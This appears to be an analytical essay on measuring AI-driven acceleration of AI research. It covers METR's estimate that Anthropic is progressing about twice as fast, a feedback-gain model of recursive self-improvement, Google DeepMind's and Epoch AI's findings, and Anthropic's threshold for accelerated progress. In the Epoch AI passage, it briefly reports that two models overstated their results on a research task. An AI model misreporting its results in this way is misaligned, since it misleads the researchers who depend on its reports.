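METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, measures the pace of progress directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the project from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

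The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The comparison could include models that Anthropic never released, which matters because a model can help with research long before the public hears of it.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
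|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR's overall judgement, based partly on evidence it could not publish, is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous.

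The 95 per cent interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or method. Anthropic may also have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. These newer models also make it harder to argue that there was only one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, which is a possible reading of the released models alone.

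METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls this figure substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was the biggest. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI now let them try many more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though staff reported early signs of such contributions.

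METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The finding is relevant to the arguments about scarce compute and slow experiments, but outsiders can't evaluate it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include estimates of algorithmic progress, which anyone would need to improve on an r of 1. Anthropic also called off a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. The published evidence makes some acceleration likely, but the claim that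 it is about twofold and mostly due to AI depends on trusting METR's judgement.

### What a doubled pace says about G

If steady growth with feedback is 1/(1 − G) times as fast as without it, a 1.9-fold speed-up implies a G of 0.47. That simple reading needs several adjustments:

- If AI caused only 80 per cent of the increase, it made progress 1.72 times as fast, which lowers G to 0.42.
- Capability also depends on training compute, which did not speed up. If algorithms and compute had contributed equally before, algorithms must now be improving 2.8 times as fast, which raises G to 0.64.
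- With both adjustments, G is 0.59.
- AI was already helping with research before October 2025. If G was 0.2 then, the unadjusted estimate rises from 0.47 to 0.58.

A value of 0.59 is close to the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues' figures give, but the agreement may be luck. A larger problem is that the formula applies only after growth has settled, and one year is too short for that. The next table shows when algorithmic progress would reach 1.9 times its original pace, and how fast it would be a year later, if feedback went from zero to full strength at once, outside inputs doubled research effort every year, and there were no delays.

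| G | Time to reach 1.9 times the old pace | Pace one year later | Eventual pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27 months | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 16 months | 2.8 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 11 months | 3.8 times | No limit |
| 1.2 | 9 months | 6.1 times | No limit |

All four cases pass through 1.9, so that figure alone cannot show which side of the threshold AI research is on. Matching METR's twelve months to a row would be a mistake, because AI's contribution grew gradually and METR measured an average over the year. A second measurement a year later would be much more informative, because by then the pace differs almost threefold between the top and bottom rows.

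Burtsev's model also distinguishes fast progress from a gain above 1. Burtsev recommends estimating the strength of feedback and the rise in research difficulty over several development cycles, rather than relying on the slope of benchmark scores.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks METR's finding implies a much larger speedup in researchers' work. She reasons that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, researchers must then be working four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the figure today at about ten. Anthropic's staff gave an average of about twelve in informal Slack polls.

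Her estimate is sensitive to labour's share of research effort. If that share is a third, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, the range of four to nine becomes eight to 27. The staff polls add little support, because people voted with emoji and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. G depends on how much the next improvement will add, and even a reliable tenfold figure would measure only AI's contribution so far.

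Cotra makes a stronger argument about what would keep the pace doubled. If AI made researchers ten times as fast and then stopped improving, progress would speed up, then gradually slow towards its old rate as research got harder. Sustaining the faster pace requires AI's contribution to keep growing. If Anthropic is still progressing twice as fast in late 2027 without faster growth in compute or hiring, that will be good evidence of continuing feedback, but not of a gain above 1.

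### Google DeepMind and Epoch AI

Decrypt reported in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026) that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

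In a later interview, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (November 2026). Both statements can be true, because AI can do much of the work without changing the pace if it mainly makes up for research getting harder. The situation may also have changed since October. The index is better evidence about pace than a remark in an interview, but it cannot rule out weak feedback. A G of 0.1 would make algorithms improve only 11 per cent faster, which could easily go unnoticed in benchmark scores.

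A steady pace at one company doesn't rule out an acceleration at another. Anthropic may use AI more effectively, or its earlier progress may have been unusually slow. But if AI had made a large self-sustaining acceleration possible for anyone with a leading model, Google DeepMind should have been among the first to notice. Its October report is therefore a good reason not to treat METR's figure as typical of the industry.

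In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), Epoch AI tested the narrower question of whether AI could make a discovery that people had only recently made. It asked models to invent a training method as good as a new human one that they had not seen. Epoch AI reported that, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2 per cent, and that both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

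This is strong evidence that those two models could not replace the people who invented that method. It is much weaker evidence about G, because an AI that never has an original idea can still raise research effort by running experiments for people who do. The test also stops working once new models have been trained on text that describes the answer, so repeating it requires unpublished discoveries.

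### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic uses its own threshold for AI-driven progress to decide when stricter safety commitments apply. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the faster progress, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

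Whether Anthropic had met this threshold was disputed for months. In August, it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing for its sale of shares, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra interpreted METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already crossed it. In the amended S-1 of 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold,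 based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

The factor-of-two threshold compares the pace of progress with the past while staff and chips are still growing, whereas criticality concerns what would happen if they stopped growing. Suppose outside inputs double research effort every year and training compute plays no part. A laboratory with a G of 0.5 would eventually progress twice as fast as it would without AI, and would stay at that pace. If G jumped from zero to 1.05, the laboratory would be supercritical for about 11 months before its pace had doubled. A laboratory can therefore reach the factor-of-two threshold well before criticality, after it, or without ever becoming critical.

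A doubled pace is still a reasonable threshold. It halves the time available to test each new level of capability, whatever the value of G, and a company can measure its pace more easily than its gain. Including expected progress also lets the company act before the speed-up arrives. But outsiders have to take the company's word for both the measurement and the forecast.

### Measurements that would settle the question

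Researchers have proposed many measurements that could replace these rough estimates. Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could collect and publish, and Burtsev adds several quantities from his model.

| Measurement | What it would help to determine |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, and gains from new algorithms at several model sizes | The return to research, and how much better algorithms raise capability with fixed chips |
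| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers, year by year | How fast research effort is growing, and AI's share of it |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, counted separately, and how they spend their time | Which human tasks still hold research back |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | AI's contribution, without relying on staff surveys |
| Research output of teams with older and newer models | How much each gain in capability adds to research effort |
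| Time before an improvement speeds up later research, and the share of improvements that survive testing | How fast feedback acts, and how much of it developers lose |

Comparing teams would fill the largest gap, because Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence on how research effort responds to capability. A laboratory could assign models to teams at random and compare what the teams achieve. The effects of small differences between models would be hard to detect. If the output of otherwise equal teams typically varied by about 50 per cent, distinguishing a 9 per cent effect from a 15 per cent one would take roughly 870 teams in each group when the models are one index point apart. With models five points apart, about 35 in each group would be enough, but that is still a lot for one laboratory, and the result would be an average over all five points.

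Secrecy is another obstacle, since Anthropic regards details of its algorithmic progress as commercially sensitive. But G is a single number, and publishing it would not disclose how an algorithm works. A company could let an outside evaluator calculate G from private data and publish only the result, its uncertainty and the method. Competitors might still learn something about how fast the company was progressing, but much less than they would from the data.

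With several such results, researchers could try to extrapolate as Fermi did. If G were 0.4 at one index score and 0.56 ten points later, a straight line would reach 1 after about another 27 points. Fermi could trust his line because he knew how neutron leakage changes with the size of a pile. Nobody has a comparable theory of how G changes with capability, and a single new skill or a shortage of chips could push G above or below the line.
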